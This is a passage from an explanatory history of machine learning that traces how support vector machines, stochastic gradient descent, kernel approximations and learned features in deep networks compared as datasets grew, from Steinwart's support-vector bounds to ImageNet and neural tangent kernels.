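The number of support vectors grows in proportion to $n$ if the labels are noisy. Let $B$ be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. In *Sparseness of Support Vector Machines*, Steinwart (2003) proved that with a Gaussian kernel, the share of training examples that become support vectors is at least about $B$ once $n$ is large enough. In a follow-up paper with nearly the same title, Steinwart showed that this share tends to $2B$ for the standard SVM.

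One can see where the $2B$ comes from by using the fact that the primal and dual problems have the same value at the solution:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i = \sum_i \alpha_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

So the multipliers add up to at least $C\sum_i \xi_i$. None of them exceeds $C$, which means that there must be at least $\sum_i \xi_i$ support vectors. This total slack is $n$ times the average hinge loss. At a point where a fraction $p$ of the examples are positive, the average hinge loss is at least $2p$ or $2(1-p)$, whichever is smaller, and this is twice the error rate of the best possible answer there. Averaged over all points, it gives $2B$, so there are at least about $2Bn$ support vectors. (The argument requires the training loss to be close to the loss on new data, and Steinwart's conditions on how fast the penalty on $\|w\|$ may relax ensure that.)

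If the best possible classifier is wrong 10% of the time, an SVM trained on a million examples will have about 200,000 support vectors. It has to store them and compare each new input with all of them, so more training data also slows classification. The SVM that Cortes and Vapnik trained on MNIST took two seconds per digit with about 25,000 stored images. A neural network of fixed size takes the same time to classify a digit no matter how many examples it was trained on.

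The version that penalises squared slack, which Cortes and Vapnik used in their own experiments, can need far more support vectors. As the dataset grows, its share of support vectors tends to the probability that an example falls where there is any uncertainty about the label. If two classes follow overlapping bell curves, the label is uncertain everywhere, so nearly every example becomes a support vector even if $B$ is tiny. Steinwart proved that the share falls to zero when the labels have no noise, at least for an SVM without the constant $b$. Handwritten digits have almost no label noise, so the early experiments had tested kernel methods on unusually favourable data.

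### Three sources of error

Bottou and Bousquet argued in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (NIPS 2007) that the volume of data grows in proportion to the available computing power, because computers generate data as well as process it. They concluded that learning algorithms need running times roughly proportional to the number of training examples, $n$. If computers become twice as fast and there is twice as much data, an algorithm whose running time grows like $n^2$ takes twice as long as before, and one whose running time grows like $n^3$ takes four times as long. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent Tricks*, Bottou (2012) judged that data had grown faster than processor speed over the previous decade.

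Bottou and Bousquet's main contribution was to include computing time in the theory of learning. Let $f^*$ be the best of all possible functions and $f^*_F$ the best one in the family $F$ that the learner uses. Let $f_n$ be the function in $F$ with the lowest empirical risk on $n$ examples. A real program stops early and returns some other function $\tilde f_n$, whose empirical risk is within a tolerance $\rho$ of the minimum. Its excess error is then the sum of three parts:

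$$R(\tilde f_n) - R(f^*) = \underbrace{R(f^*_F) - R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(f_n) - R(f^*_F)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{R(\tilde f_n) - R(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

The approximation error comes from the limited family of functions, the estimation error from the limited data, and the optimisation error from incomplete training. Each is an average over possible training sets. A larger family reduces the approximation error but increases the estimation error and usually the training time. More examples reduce the estimation error but take longer to process, while a looser tolerance saves time but increases the optimisation error.

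The learner chooses $F$, $n$ and $\rho$ to minimise the sum, within limits on the number of examples and computing time. Bottou and Bousquet call a problem small-scale if the number of examples is the limit that matters, and large-scale if computing time is. The same dataset can therefore pose a large-scale problem for a slow algorithm and a small-scale one for a fast algorithm.

In a small-scale problem, the learner uses all the examples and trains until the optimisation error is negligible. It then has to balance approximation error against estimation error, which structural risk minimisation was meant to do. Training an SVM on the postal digits was a problem of this kind, and an exact solution took little computation.

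In a large-scale problem, the time spent on an exact solution could be used to process more examples. A slow solver may not finish unless some of the data is left out, which increases the estimation error. Bottou and Bousquet also argued that there is little point in minimising the empirical risk very precisely, since it only approximates the expected risk. Joachims had already seen signs of this with SVMlight.

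### Why the worst optimiser can learn best

Bottou and Bousquet compared four algorithms for finding the $d$ weights of a model. Gradient descent calculates the gradient over all $n$ examples before each step. Second-order gradient descent also multiplies the gradient by a matrix that corrects for the curvature of the objective, so its steps head more directly for the minimum. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one randomly chosen example for each step and scales step $t$ in proportion to $1/t$. The fourth algorithm is SGD with the curvature correction.

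The table leaves out constant factors. Here $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature at the minimum, and $\nu$ depends on how much the gradients of single examples vary. The estimation error falls in proportion to $\big(\tfrac{d}{n}\log\tfrac{n}{d}\big)^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is between 1/2 and 1.

| Algorithm | Time per step | Steps to reach tolerance $\rho$ | Time to reach tolerance $\rho$ | Time to reach excess error $\varepsilon$ |
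|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $nd$ | $\kappa\log\frac{1}{\rho}$ | $nd\kappa\log\frac{1}{\rho}$ | $\frac{d^2\kappa}{\varepsilon^{1/\alpha}}\log^2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$ |
| Second-order gradient descent | $d^2+nd$ | $\log\log\frac{1}{\rho}$ | $(d^2+nd)\log\log\frac{1}{\rho}$ | $\frac{d^2}{\varepsilon^{1/\alpha}}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$ |
| SGD | $d$ | $\frac{\nu\kappa^2}{\rho}$ | $\frac{d\nu\kappa^2}{\rho}$ | $\frac{d\nu\kappa^2}{\varepsilon}$ |
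| Second-order SGD | $d^2$ | $\frac{\nu}{\rho}$ | $\frac{d^2\nu}{\rho}$ | $\frac{d^2\nu}{\varepsilon}$ |

As the third column shows, gradient descent needs only a fixed number of extra steps to make $\rho$ ten times smaller, while SGD needs ten times as many steps in total. But an SGD step takes only $1/n$ as much computation. With a million examples and $\kappa$ and $\nu$ set to 1, gradient descent has to process an example about 7 million times to reach a tolerance of 0.001, while SGD has to do so only 1,000 times. For a tolerance of one in a billion, the counts are about 21 million for gradient descent and a billion for SGD.

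With 100 weights and a million examples, the estimation error is about 0.0009 even at the fastest rate, $\alpha = 1$, so optimising to a tolerance far below 0.001 barely changes the error on new data. The last column therefore sets both the tolerance and the estimation error to about $\varepsilon$, and uses only as many examples as that requires. At the slowest rate, $\alpha = 1/2$, reducing the excess error tenfold takes gradient descent more than a hundred times as long, and SGD ten times as long. Bottou and Bousquet concluded that stochastic algorithms generalise best "despite being the worst optimization algorithms".

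The number of examples does not appear in SGD's time to reach a given tolerance. The easiest way to see why is to estimate an average. Suppose the model is a single number $w$ and the loss on an example $x$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-x)^2$. With steps of $1/t$, SGD computes

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \tfrac{1}{t}(w_{t-1} - x_t),$$

which is exactly the average of the first $t$ examples. If the examples have a variance of 1, the expected excess error after $t$ fresh examples is $1/(2t)$. It takes 500 examples to bring this down to 0.001, whether the dataset contains 500 or a billion. In the same way, the precision of an opinion poll depends on how many people it asks and hardly at all on the population of the country. Bottou adds that SGD on a stream of new examples reduces the expected risk directly, because every example comes from the true distribution.

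This comparison uses upper bounds for very large problems, and the constants can reverse it. SGD's time is proportional to $\kappa^2$, while gradient descent's is proportional to $\kappa$. In the case with a million examples, if $\kappa$ is 10,000, gradient descent is slightly faster even for a tolerance of 0.001. The curvature correction removes $\kappa$ but makes each step take $d$ times as long.

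### When more examples stop helping

Extra examples reduce the estimation error but not the approximation error of a fixed family. Suppose one family has 100 weights and an approximation error of 5%, and a richer one has 10,000 weights and an approximation error of 1%. If the estimation error is $d/n$ and training is complete, the excess errors are as follows.

| Examples | Small family | Rich family |
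|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6% | over 100% |
| 100,000 | 5.1% | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.01% | 2% |
| 10,000,000 | 5.001% | 1.1% |

With 10,000 examples, the rich family is useless, and a researcher would be right to worry about capacity. The two families have equal error at about 250,000 examples. With a million, restricting the small family further could reduce error by at most 0.01 percentage points, because that is all its remaining estimation error, while switching to the rich family reduces it by three points. Much of the theory behind the SVM was about keeping estimation error low, which is most valuable when data are scarce.

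A rich family of functions still has estimation error at 100,000 examples, so capacity control still matters. But the best size for the family increases with the data, and a researcher who keeps a small family because its generalisation bound is tight loses most of the benefit of a large dataset.

Bottou and Bousquet did not prove this last point. They kept the family fixed and left out the approximation error, because they did not think they could treat it meaningfully without addressing the "thorny issue of feature selection". The point follows from how the error splits into parts, but how much a richer family gains on real data has to be found by experiment.

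Kernel methods differ in how closely they can approximate a boundary as the data accumulate. A linear SVM chooses from a fixed and fairly small family of boundaries. A Gaussian kernel can approximate any continuous boundary as closely as one likes, so in principle its approximation error can go to zero as the dataset grows and the regularisation penalty is relaxed. The immediate problem with using a Gaussian kernel on large datasets was the computing time needed to use all the data.

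### Training an SVM one example at a time

Researchers who worked on SVMs soon adopted SGD. In *Pegasos*, Shalev-Shwartz, Singer and Srebro (2007) applied it to the primal form of the linear SVM, omitting the constant $b$ and minimising the average hinge loss plus a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$.

Starting from $w = 0$, step $t$ of the program goes as follows:

1. Pick a training example $(x_i, y_i)$ at random and check whether $y_i\, w\cdot x_i$ is below 1.
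2. Multiply $w$ by $1 - 1/t$.
3. If the result of the check was yes, add $y_i x_i/(\lambda t)$ to $w$.

Pegasos is close to Rosenblatt's perceptron, except that it also shrinks the weights and corrects for examples it classifies correctly by too small a margin. In a longer version of the paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the average of the weight vectors comes within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum after about $1/(\lambda\varepsilon)$ steps, ignoring logarithms, whereas earlier analyses of SGD for SVMs had required about $1/\varepsilon^2$. The new bound does not depend on the number of examples either. So Pegasos still has an optimisation guarantee for any dataset, but the guarantee allows a small error and a small chance of failure from the random choice of examples.

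The running time of Pegasos depends more on the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, than on the size of the training set. It took 0.32 seconds on a forest-cover task with 522,911 examples and 0.16 seconds on a news task with 781,265, because $\lambda$ was a hundred times smaller for the forest data.

The news task comes from RCV1, a collection of Reuters stories much larger than the one Joachims used in 1998. The program must recognise one broad category, CCAT, from 47,152 word features. Bottou's web page *Stochastic Gradient Descent (v.2)* gives these results for a linear SVM, with times that exclude loading the data.

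| Program | Training time | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| SVMlight | about 16,000 seconds | 6.02% |
| SVM-Perf | about 45 seconds | 6.03% |
| LIBLINEAR | 2.5 seconds | 6.02% |
| Plain SGD | under 1 second | 6.02% |

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reduced the training time from about four and a half hours with SVMlight to less than a second, with no loss of accuracy. Part of the difference arises because SVMlight was built to handle any kernel, while the other programs are specialised for linear classifiers. SVM-Perf, a later program by Joachims, shows how much time specialisation alone could save. Like SGD, LIBLINEAR updates the weights after each example, but it works on the dual problem.

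Changing the objective affected test error more than changing the solver did. With logistic regression and a much weaker penalty, every program Bottou tried had a test error of about 5.1%, which meant about 200 fewer mistakes on the same 23,149 test stories than with the earlier objective.

In another test, Bottou trained a conditional random field to divide sentences into phrases. A standard solver took about 3,000 seconds, reduced the objective to 9,042 and scored 93.74% on new sentences. A version of SGD that averages its weights took 134 seconds and scored 93.79%, even though it stopped at a clearly worse objective of 9,204. The two scores are practically the same, so the standard solver's extra 48 minutes did not improve the result.

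Bottou tested SGD on convex problems to see whether the algorithm itself caused the trouble people associated with it. They knew SGD mainly from backpropagation, so the trouble could have come from the networks instead. SGD worked well on linear SVMs, so the algorithm was not to blame. Bottou suspected that programming errors had also harmed its reputation, because SGD often seems to work, slowly and erratically, even when the program calculates the gradient slightly wrong. For two decades people had been asking him how to set the learning rate, and he found that most of them had incorrect gradients.

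### Kernels without the full table

The speed of Pegasos depends on storing $w$ as a list of numbers. With a Gaussian kernel, $w$ has infinitely many coordinates, so the program has to represent it by the examples that contributed to it. Checking a new example can then require comparing it with up to $n$ stored ones, which makes the total time roughly $n/(\lambda\varepsilon)$. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues pointed out that the running time therefore depends on $n$, although the number of steps still does not.

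The kernel trick avoids computing features by comparing pairs of examples instead. This saved a great deal of computation when there were 7,300 postal digits and 183 million features, each a product of pixels. With a million examples, computing features can take less computation than comparing pairs, provided that a few thousand features can approximate the kernel.

The Nyström method does this by sampling. It computes only $m$ randomly chosen columns of the kernel table and estimates the rest from them. In the notation of *Improved Nyström Low-Rank Approximation and Error Analysis*, $E$ contains the $m$ columns, $W$ is the small table for the $m$ chosen examples alone, and the full table is approximately

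$$K \approx E\,W^{-1}E^{\top}.$$

If the points are 1 and 2 and the kernel is ordinary multiplication, the first column is $(1, 2)$ and $W$ is 1. The formula gives $2 \times 2 / 1 = 4$ for the missing comparison of 2 with itself, which is exact because this kernel has only one feature. In general the result is approximate, and using more columns improves it.

Williams and Seeger (2001), in *Using the Nystroem Method to Speed Up Kernel Machines*, showed that approximating the full table for $n$ examples from $m$ of its columns reduces the computation for methods that use the whole table from the order of $n^3$ to $m^2n$. With 60,000 examples and 1,000 columns, that is 3,600 times less work, and the columns fit in about half a gigabyte. On postal digits and a dataset on abalone, a shellfish, they could make $m$ much smaller than $n$ without a significant loss of accuracy.

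Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, also published at NIPS in 2007, chose features without looking at the data at all. They started from a classical theorem by Bochner, which implies that a Gaussian kernel is an average of cosine waves:

$$e^{-\|x-z\|^2/2\sigma^2} = \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[\cos(\omega\cdot(x-z))\big],$$

where each coordinate of $\omega$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sigma$. Since $\cos(a-b) = \cos a\cos b + \sin a\sin b$, each wave is an inner product of two features of $x$ with the same two features of $z$. The method draws $D$ random vectors $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_D$, computes $\cos(\omega_j\cdot x)$ and $\sin(\omega_j\cdot x)$ for each, divides them by $\sqrt{D}$ and trains a linear model on the results. For a given pair of examples, the probability that the approximate kernel is off by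 $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-D\varepsilon^2/2}$. With $D = 5{,}000$, an error of 0.05 has a probability below 0.4%.

Such a model is in effect a neural network with one hidden layer of cosine units. The first layer's random weights stay fixed and training adjusts only the last layer's weights, so the training problem is still convex.

Rahimi and Recht also proposed random binning, which lays grids with random cell sizes and positions over the inputs. Each feature records whether an example falls into a particular cell. In one dimension, two points at distance $r$ share a cell of width $\delta$ with probability $1 - r/\delta$ if $r$ is at most $\delta$, and never otherwise. Averaging this probability over suitable random widths gives the sharply peaked Laplacian kernel.

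They compared both kinds of features against an exact SVM and the Core Vector Machine, a fast approximate solver. The tasks were predicting income from 32,000 census records and predicting forest cover type from 522,000 sets of measurements.

| Method | Census: error and time | Forest cover: error and time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact SVM | 15.1%, 7 minutes | 2.2%, 44 hours |
| Core Vector Machine | 14.8%, 73 minutes | 2.3%, 7.5 hours |
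| Random cosine features | 14.9%, 9 seconds | 11.6%, 71 minutes |
| Random binning | 15.3%, 1.5 minutes | 2.2%, 25 minutes |

Random binning matched the exact SVM on the forest data in about a hundredth of the time. The cosine features made five times as many errors there, although they had done well on the census data. Rahimi and Recht explained that binning suits tasks that require something close to memorising the examples, for which an SVM needs many support vectors. They said the smooth cosine features suit tasks that depend on interpolating between examples. Users therefore have to find out by trial which features suit their data.

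The forest data also showed how much a rich family of functions can gain from more examples. With random binning, doubling the training set reduced the test error by up to 40%, and the error was still falling at the full half a million examples. A solver that could handle only some of them would therefore have produced a noticeably less accurate classifier.

A closer approximation of the kernel did not always give a better classifier. *Kernel Approximation Methods for Speech Recognition* found that, in large speech-recognition tests, the Nyström method approximated the kernel better than random cosine features but did worse when used for learning. Adding a feature-selection procedure made the kernel models competitive with fully connected neural networks.

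Exact kernel SVMs remained useful on datasets of moderate size. Glasmachers (2022), in *Recipe for Fast Large-scale SVM Training*, describes them as often highly accurate, particularly on tabular data, but slow to train, and slower as datasets grow.

### Convexity without exact solutions

Bottou and Bousquet's results for SGD depend on convexity. They assumed a model that is linear in its weights and a smooth convex loss, so that the empirical risk has a single minimum, and they had to smooth the corner of the hinge loss to include the SVM. The proof for Pegasos also uses convexity, and it requires the objective to curve upwards in every direction, which the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ ensures. Without such assumptions, SGD may never reach a given tolerance, because it can settle in a poor local minimum.

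Their analysis therefore weakened the case for exact optimisation and for methods that need a large kernel table, but not the case for convex problems. A researcher with a million examples could accept all of it and still solve a convex problem by training a linear SVM with SGD, as Bottou did.

Large datasets removed one objection to neural networks, that their training never reaches an exact minimum, because an exact minimum was no longer needed. Researchers had trained networks by stochastic gradient descent since the 1980s, so the time for one pass through the data was proportional to the number of training examples. The finished network also did not grow with the training set. But no theorem guaranteed that a few passes would lead to good weights, and the early evidence that they often did came from experiments.

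## Why did learned features overtake fixed kernels?

By 2007, stochastic gradient descent could train a neural network, a linear SVM or a model with random kernel features on a million examples, so training time no longer decided which to use. The models still differed in their features, which a kernel fixes before training and a network with hidden layers learns from the data. In *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, Bengio and LeCun (2007) suggested that kernel machines were "little more than souped-up template matchers" and argued that for tasks such as vision, whether features were learned mattered more than convexity.

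### Matching against stored examples

With a Gaussian kernel, an SVM's answer depends mostly on the support vectors that resemble the input pixel by pixel, because the kernel is close to zero for the rest. By this measure, a capital U is closer to an O in the same place than to another U a few pixels to the side, because it shares more pixels with the O. The SVM can still recognise shifted Us, but only if it has stored Us in many positions. It also needs stored examples of different sizes, slants and stroke widths.

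These requirements multiply. Suppose a program has to find two small motifs, each 5 by 5 pixels, in an image of a million pixels, and each motif can appear in any of 1,000 places. A template matcher needs a template for each of the million combinations of places, and comparing them all with the image takes $10^{12}$ operations. A layered model can instead run one small detector per motif over the 1,000 places and combine the results, which takes about 50,000 operations. If the detector uses the same weights everywhere, an example of a motif in one place also helps the model find it elsewhere.

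Bengio and LeCun compared this with the design of computer chips. A chip could add two 16-bit numbers by looking up the answer in a table, but the table would need 4.3 billion rows. Real chips use a chain of 16 small adders, each of which passes its carry to the next.

Part of the argument is proven for the Gaussian kernel. A weighted sum of $k$ Gaussians of equal width changes sign at most $2k$ times along any straight line. If a line has to cross the boundary between two classes 19 times, the SVM therefore needs at least 10 support vectors, even if the crossings are as regular as a sine wave's and a short formula would describe them all.

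### Parity

Parity is the standard example of a function that varies a lot. The label of a $d$-bit input is $+1$ if the number of ones is even and $-1$ if it is odd. With two bits, this is the exclusive-or problem with the labels reversed. Changing any one bit changes the label, so an input's nearest neighbours all have the opposite label. A chain of $d-1$ exclusive-or gates computes parity exactly, so 29 gates are enough for 30 bits.

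Gaussians centred on the inputs can compute parity. The squared distance between two inputs is the number of bits in which they differ, so if they differ in $k$ bits the kernel is $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma = e^{-1/2\sigma^2}$ lies between 0 and 1. For two bits, we can place a Gaussian of weight 1 on each of the even inputs, 00 and 11. The even inputs then score $1+\gamma^2$ and the odd ones $2\gamma$. The difference is $(1-\gamma)^2$, which is positive, so subtracting a suitable constant gives every input the right sign. The same construction works for $d$ bits, with a difference of $(1-\gamma)^d$, but it uses $2^{d-1}$ Gaussians, which is about 537 million for 30 bits.

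Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, proved that no choice of weights can manage with fewer. They first show that, without a constant, every input needs a Gaussian whose weight has the same sign as the input's label. Pair each input that ends in 0 with the one that ends in 1 and is otherwise identical, and call their weights $a$ and $a'$. For inputs ending in 0, the pair acts like a single Gaussian of weight $a+\gamma a'$. For inputs ending in 1, it acts like one of weight $a'+\gamma a$. Each half of the inputs is a parity problem with one bit fewer, so if the claim holds for $d-1$ bits and the input ending in 0 is even, then

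$$a+\gamma a' > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad a'+\gamma a < 0.$$

Both can hold only if $a$ is positive and $a'$ is negative, so the claim also holds for $d$ bits.

Adding a constant to the score has the same effect as adding a fixed amount to all $2^d$ weights, because every input has the same set of distances to the others. An input without a Gaussian therefore has a total weight equal to this fixed amount. Even and odd inputs must have total weights of opposite signs, so all the inputs without a Gaussian must have the same label, and at most half of the inputs can lack one.

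An SVM centres each Gaussian on a training example, so it needs at least 537 million examples to classify all 30-bit inputs correctly.

### How far the proof reaches

The theorem applies to classifiers that label every input correctly using Gaussians of a single width centred on possible inputs. If training can move the centres, $d+1$ Gaussians are enough to solve parity. A single hidden layer therefore needs few units for this problem if it learns its features, so the example is better evidence against fixed features than against shallow models.

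Bengio and colleagues only conjectured that similar limits hold for other local kernels. For continuous inputs such as pixels, they based an argument on parity but did not prove it. Kůrková and Sanguineti (2015), in *Model complexities of shallow networks representing highly varying functions*, later studied other kinds of one-hidden-layer network too, and considered the size of the output weights as well as the number of units.

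The case for depth relied on a theorem about logic circuits that Johan Håstad proved in the 1980s. For every number of layers $k$, some functions have a small circuit with $k+1$ layers but need an exponentially large one with $k$ layers. Bengio and LeCun went further and claimed that most functions with a compact deep form have no compact shallow one. They also believed that vision and language require such functions, which no theorem about circuits can establish.

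A compact solution may also be impossible to find. Suppose the label is the parity of some secret subset of the bits. A small network can represent this for any subset, but the online essay *The subset parity learning problem* explains that no new architecture will solve the learning problem. The gradient contains almost no information about which bits matter until the network has nearly the right subset. With clean labels, a program can find the subset by solving linear equations, but only if its author already knows that the label is a parity. So if deep networks succeed at vision, vision must be easier to learn than parity in some way that the theory of what networks can represent does not describe.

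In 2007 many researchers doubted that deep networks could be trained at all. Networks with more than two or three fully connected layers had usually done no better than shallower ones. To address this, Hinton, Osindero and Teh had proposed in 2006 training one layer at a time, without labels, to capture the structure of its input, and then applying backpropagation to the whole network. Convolutional networks had never seemed to need this initial layer-by-layer training. Bengio and LeCun suspected that sharing weights made these networks easier to train, but they had no definitive explanation.

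### Toys in clutter

MNIST digits are a mild test of the argument because they are centred on blank backgrounds. A Gaussian SVM trained with elastically distorted copies misread only 0.67% of them, about as few as a fully connected network. To get harder images, LeCun, Huang and Bottou photographed 50 toys on a turntable for *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting* (2004). The toys were four-legged animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars, all painted the same green and shown in greyscale so that only shape could identify them. Two cameras photographed each toy from many angles under six kinds of lighting. The classifiers were trained on half of the toys and tested on the other half, so they could not succeed by remembering particular toys.

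The dataset, called NORB, has an easy version with 24,300 training images of centred toys on a plain background. For the hard version, a program shifted, rotated and rescaled the toys slightly, placed them on cluttered backgrounds and added a distracting object at the edge. This version has 291,600 training images and a sixth category for images with no toy in the centre, so random guessing would be wrong 83% of the time.

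In 2004 the group could not train an SVM on the hard version. The convolutional network had an error rate of 16.7% after about 250,000 updates, less than one pass through the data. By 2007 colleagues at NEC had written a parallel SVM program that could run on 64 processors, and Bengio and LeCun reported a full comparison, with times converted to those of a single 1 GHz processor.

| Method | Error, plain background | Error, clutter | Training time, clutter | Time per test image, clutter |
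|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian SVM on pixels | 11.6% | 43.3% | 182 hours | 2.2 seconds |
| Convolutional network | 6.0% to 6.2% | 7.2% | 98 hours | 0.04 seconds |
| Gaussian SVM on the network's features | 5.9% | 5.9% | 104 hours | 0.1 seconds |

(In a talk later that year, LeCun gave the network's error in clutter as 7.8%.) After one pass through the data, which took seven hours, the network's error rate was already 16.4%, close to the 2004 result. Much of the improvement since 2004 must have come from training for longer.

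Clutter almost quadrupled the SVM's error rate, even though the cluttered version has twelve times as many training images. It raised the network's error rate by only about one percentage point. The template-matching argument implies this result. Most pixels in a cluttered image belong to the background, so the distance between two images depends mostly on their backgrounds, which a Gaussian kernel on pixels cannot ignore.

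For the last row of the table, Bengio and LeCun removed the trained network's final layer and trained a Gaussian SVM on the 100 outputs of the layer below. The images, labels, hinge loss and kernel type were the same as in the first row, and training the SVM was still a convex problem. Apart from retuning the kernel width and $C$, they only replaced the 23,328 pixel values with 100 learned features, which cut the error on cluttered images from 43.3% to 5.9%. The SVM's earlier errors were therefore due to the pixel inputs rather than to convexity or the kernel itself.

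The SVM also made about 760 fewer mistakes than the full network on the 58,320 test images, so maximising the margin still helped when the features were good. This gain is less certain than the other gain because the test images show only 25 different toys. On plain backgrounds, it was at most 0.3 points.

The experiment does not separate the effect of learning features from the effect of the network's layout. A convolutional layout can help even before any training. In 2009 Kevin Jarrett and others in LeCun's laboratory tried a convolutional network with random, untrained filters. It reached almost 63% accuracy on Caltech-101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of object, and training the filters raised this only to about 65%. But Caltech-101 offered 30 training images per category, and NORB had tens of thousands, so NORB gave the network much more to learn from.

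### ImageNet

NORB was an artificial test from a laboratory that favoured neural networks, and it gave SVMs only raw pixels. In practice, computer vision researchers designed features by hand and trained SVMs on those.

Researchers could test both approaches on the same large task, ImageNet. In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, began collecting photographs for every kind of object that has an English noun. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Li calculated that students would need more than 18 years to find and label the pictures. Workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk took two years to produce a set of 14 million images in about 22,000 categories. A yearly competition that started in 2010 used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training images.

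Each photograph has only one official label, although it may show several things, so the competition lets a program name five categories and counts a mistake only if none matches the label. The top-5 error rate is the share of mistakes. The figures up to 2014 come from the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and the later ones from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

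| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and others | SVM on hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | Linear SVMs on hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | Convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Several convolutional networks, averaged | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google | Convolutional network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | Convolutional network | 3.6% |
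| 2017 | SENet | Convolutional network | 2.3% |

NEC's features in 2010 included SIFT, which describes a small patch of an image by the directions of the edges in it. Xerox's system described each picture with a very long list of numbers that summarised how its patches differed from typical ones. Neither winner used a full kernel table, and NEC's team trained its SVM stochastically. These were the large-scale methods Bottou and Bousquet had recommended, applied to features that experts had refined for years.

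In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered the ImageNet competition with a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, that learned all its features from the pixels. Its error rate was 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training images from the full ImageNet collection. The best of the other teams used linear classifiers on hand-designed features and had an error rate of 26.2%. Even without the extra images, AlexNet made nearly 10,000 fewer mistakes on the 100,000 test photographs. The winning error rate had fallen by only 2.4 points the year before.

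AlexNet's design was not very new. According to Understanding AI, it had eight layers and 60 million weights, while a digit reader that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 weights. Researchers in the 1990s had mainly lacked a million labelled photographs and a machine that could process them. Krizhevsky trained the network in five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics processors, chips made for video games. Each has 512 small units that calculate at the same time, which suits a network that applies the same few operations at every position in an image. Understanding AI says the chips were hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor. Even if they were only fifty times faster, the same run would have taken about nine months on an ordinary processor.

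The network also included a more recent technique called dropout, which switches off hidden units at random during training to reduce overfitting. Krizhevsky and his co-authors found that removing any one of the middle layers raised the error rate of the network's first guess by about two percentage points, though each layer contained only about 1% of the weights.

Most entries in 2013 were convolutional networks. The change was slower in a second contest, where programs had to locate every object in a picture. Its 2013 winner still relied on hand-designed colour features and used a convolutional network only to adjust the scores.

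Comparing whole systems does not show which part made the difference, but researchers soon repeated the NORB experiment on a larger scale. In 2014 a Swedish team led by Ali Sharif Razavian took features from a network trained on ImageNet and used them in linear SVMs for other tasks, such as telling bird species apart. These SVMs beat most of the specialised systems built on hand-designed features. The classifier was the same convex kind as before, but its features came from a non-convex training problem that nobody could prove had been solved well.

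### Replies from the kernel side

Some researchers suspected that kernels had lost to neural networks only because nobody had run them at the same scale. These researchers had their first successes in speech recognition. In 2014, a group from IBM and elsewhere published *Kernel methods match deep neural networks on TIMIT*. TIMIT is a standard set of recordings of 630 people reading ten sentences each. In *How to Scale Up Kernel Methods*, Lu, May and colleagues (2014) used random features on 7 to 10 million training examples. Their largest models had more than 100,000 random features and 1,000 classes of sound, and so about 100 million weights, but the training problem was still convex. To make training manageable, they trained separate models on blocks of about 25,000 features and averaged the scores.

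Lu and colleagues reported that their kernel models matched well-engineered deep networks on speech and images and needed less tuning. Combining a kernel model with a network gave better results than either alone, which suggests that the two had learned different regularities.

*A Comparison Between Deep Neural Nets and Kernel Acoustic Models* (2016) found that kernels classified short slices of sound as well as networks did, but networks could make significantly fewer errors when the slices were assembled into a transcript. The networks' predictions were more decisive, which seemed to help the rest of the recognition system. Choosing models by a measure that favours decisive predictions narrowed the gap in transcription errors.

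Later kernel models closed the gap with fully connected networks. Across four speech datasets, including TIMIT, their transcription error rates ranged from 0.5 points better to 0.1 points worse than the networks'. But these kernel models had become more like networks. They used the training data to choose their random features, and they replaced the large table of output weights with the product of two smaller ones, which makes the training problem non-convex, as in LeCun's two-weight network.

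Images were more difficult, and the best results there came from kernels derived from networks. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler defined the neural tangent kernel of a network $f(x,w)$ as

$$K(x,z) = \nabla_w f(x,w) \cdot \nabla_w f(z,w).$$

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a small training step on the input $z$ changes the output for $x$. For the two-weight network $f = w_1w_2x$, the gradient is $(w_2x,\ w_1x)$ and the kernel is $(w_1^2+w_2^2)\,xz$. If training takes the weights from $(0.01, 0.01)$ to $(1,1)$, the kernel becomes 10,000 times larger. In an extremely wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training, so the result is the same as regression with a fixed kernel. Comparing this regression with an ordinary network of the same design therefore gives an estimate of how much the learned features contribute.

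In 2019, Sanjeev Arora, Simon Du and others compared a convolutional network with its tangent kernel on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The kernel classified 77% correctly, about 6 points less than the network when trained without extra techniques. Kernels from fully connected networks had reached only about 56%. Going by these figures, most of the network's advantage over those kernels came from its convolutional layout, which a kernel can copy, and a smaller part came from learning the features. Later that year, some of the same researchers raised a related kernel's accuracy to 89%, about the same as AlexNet's, by adding preprocessing based on patches of the training images.

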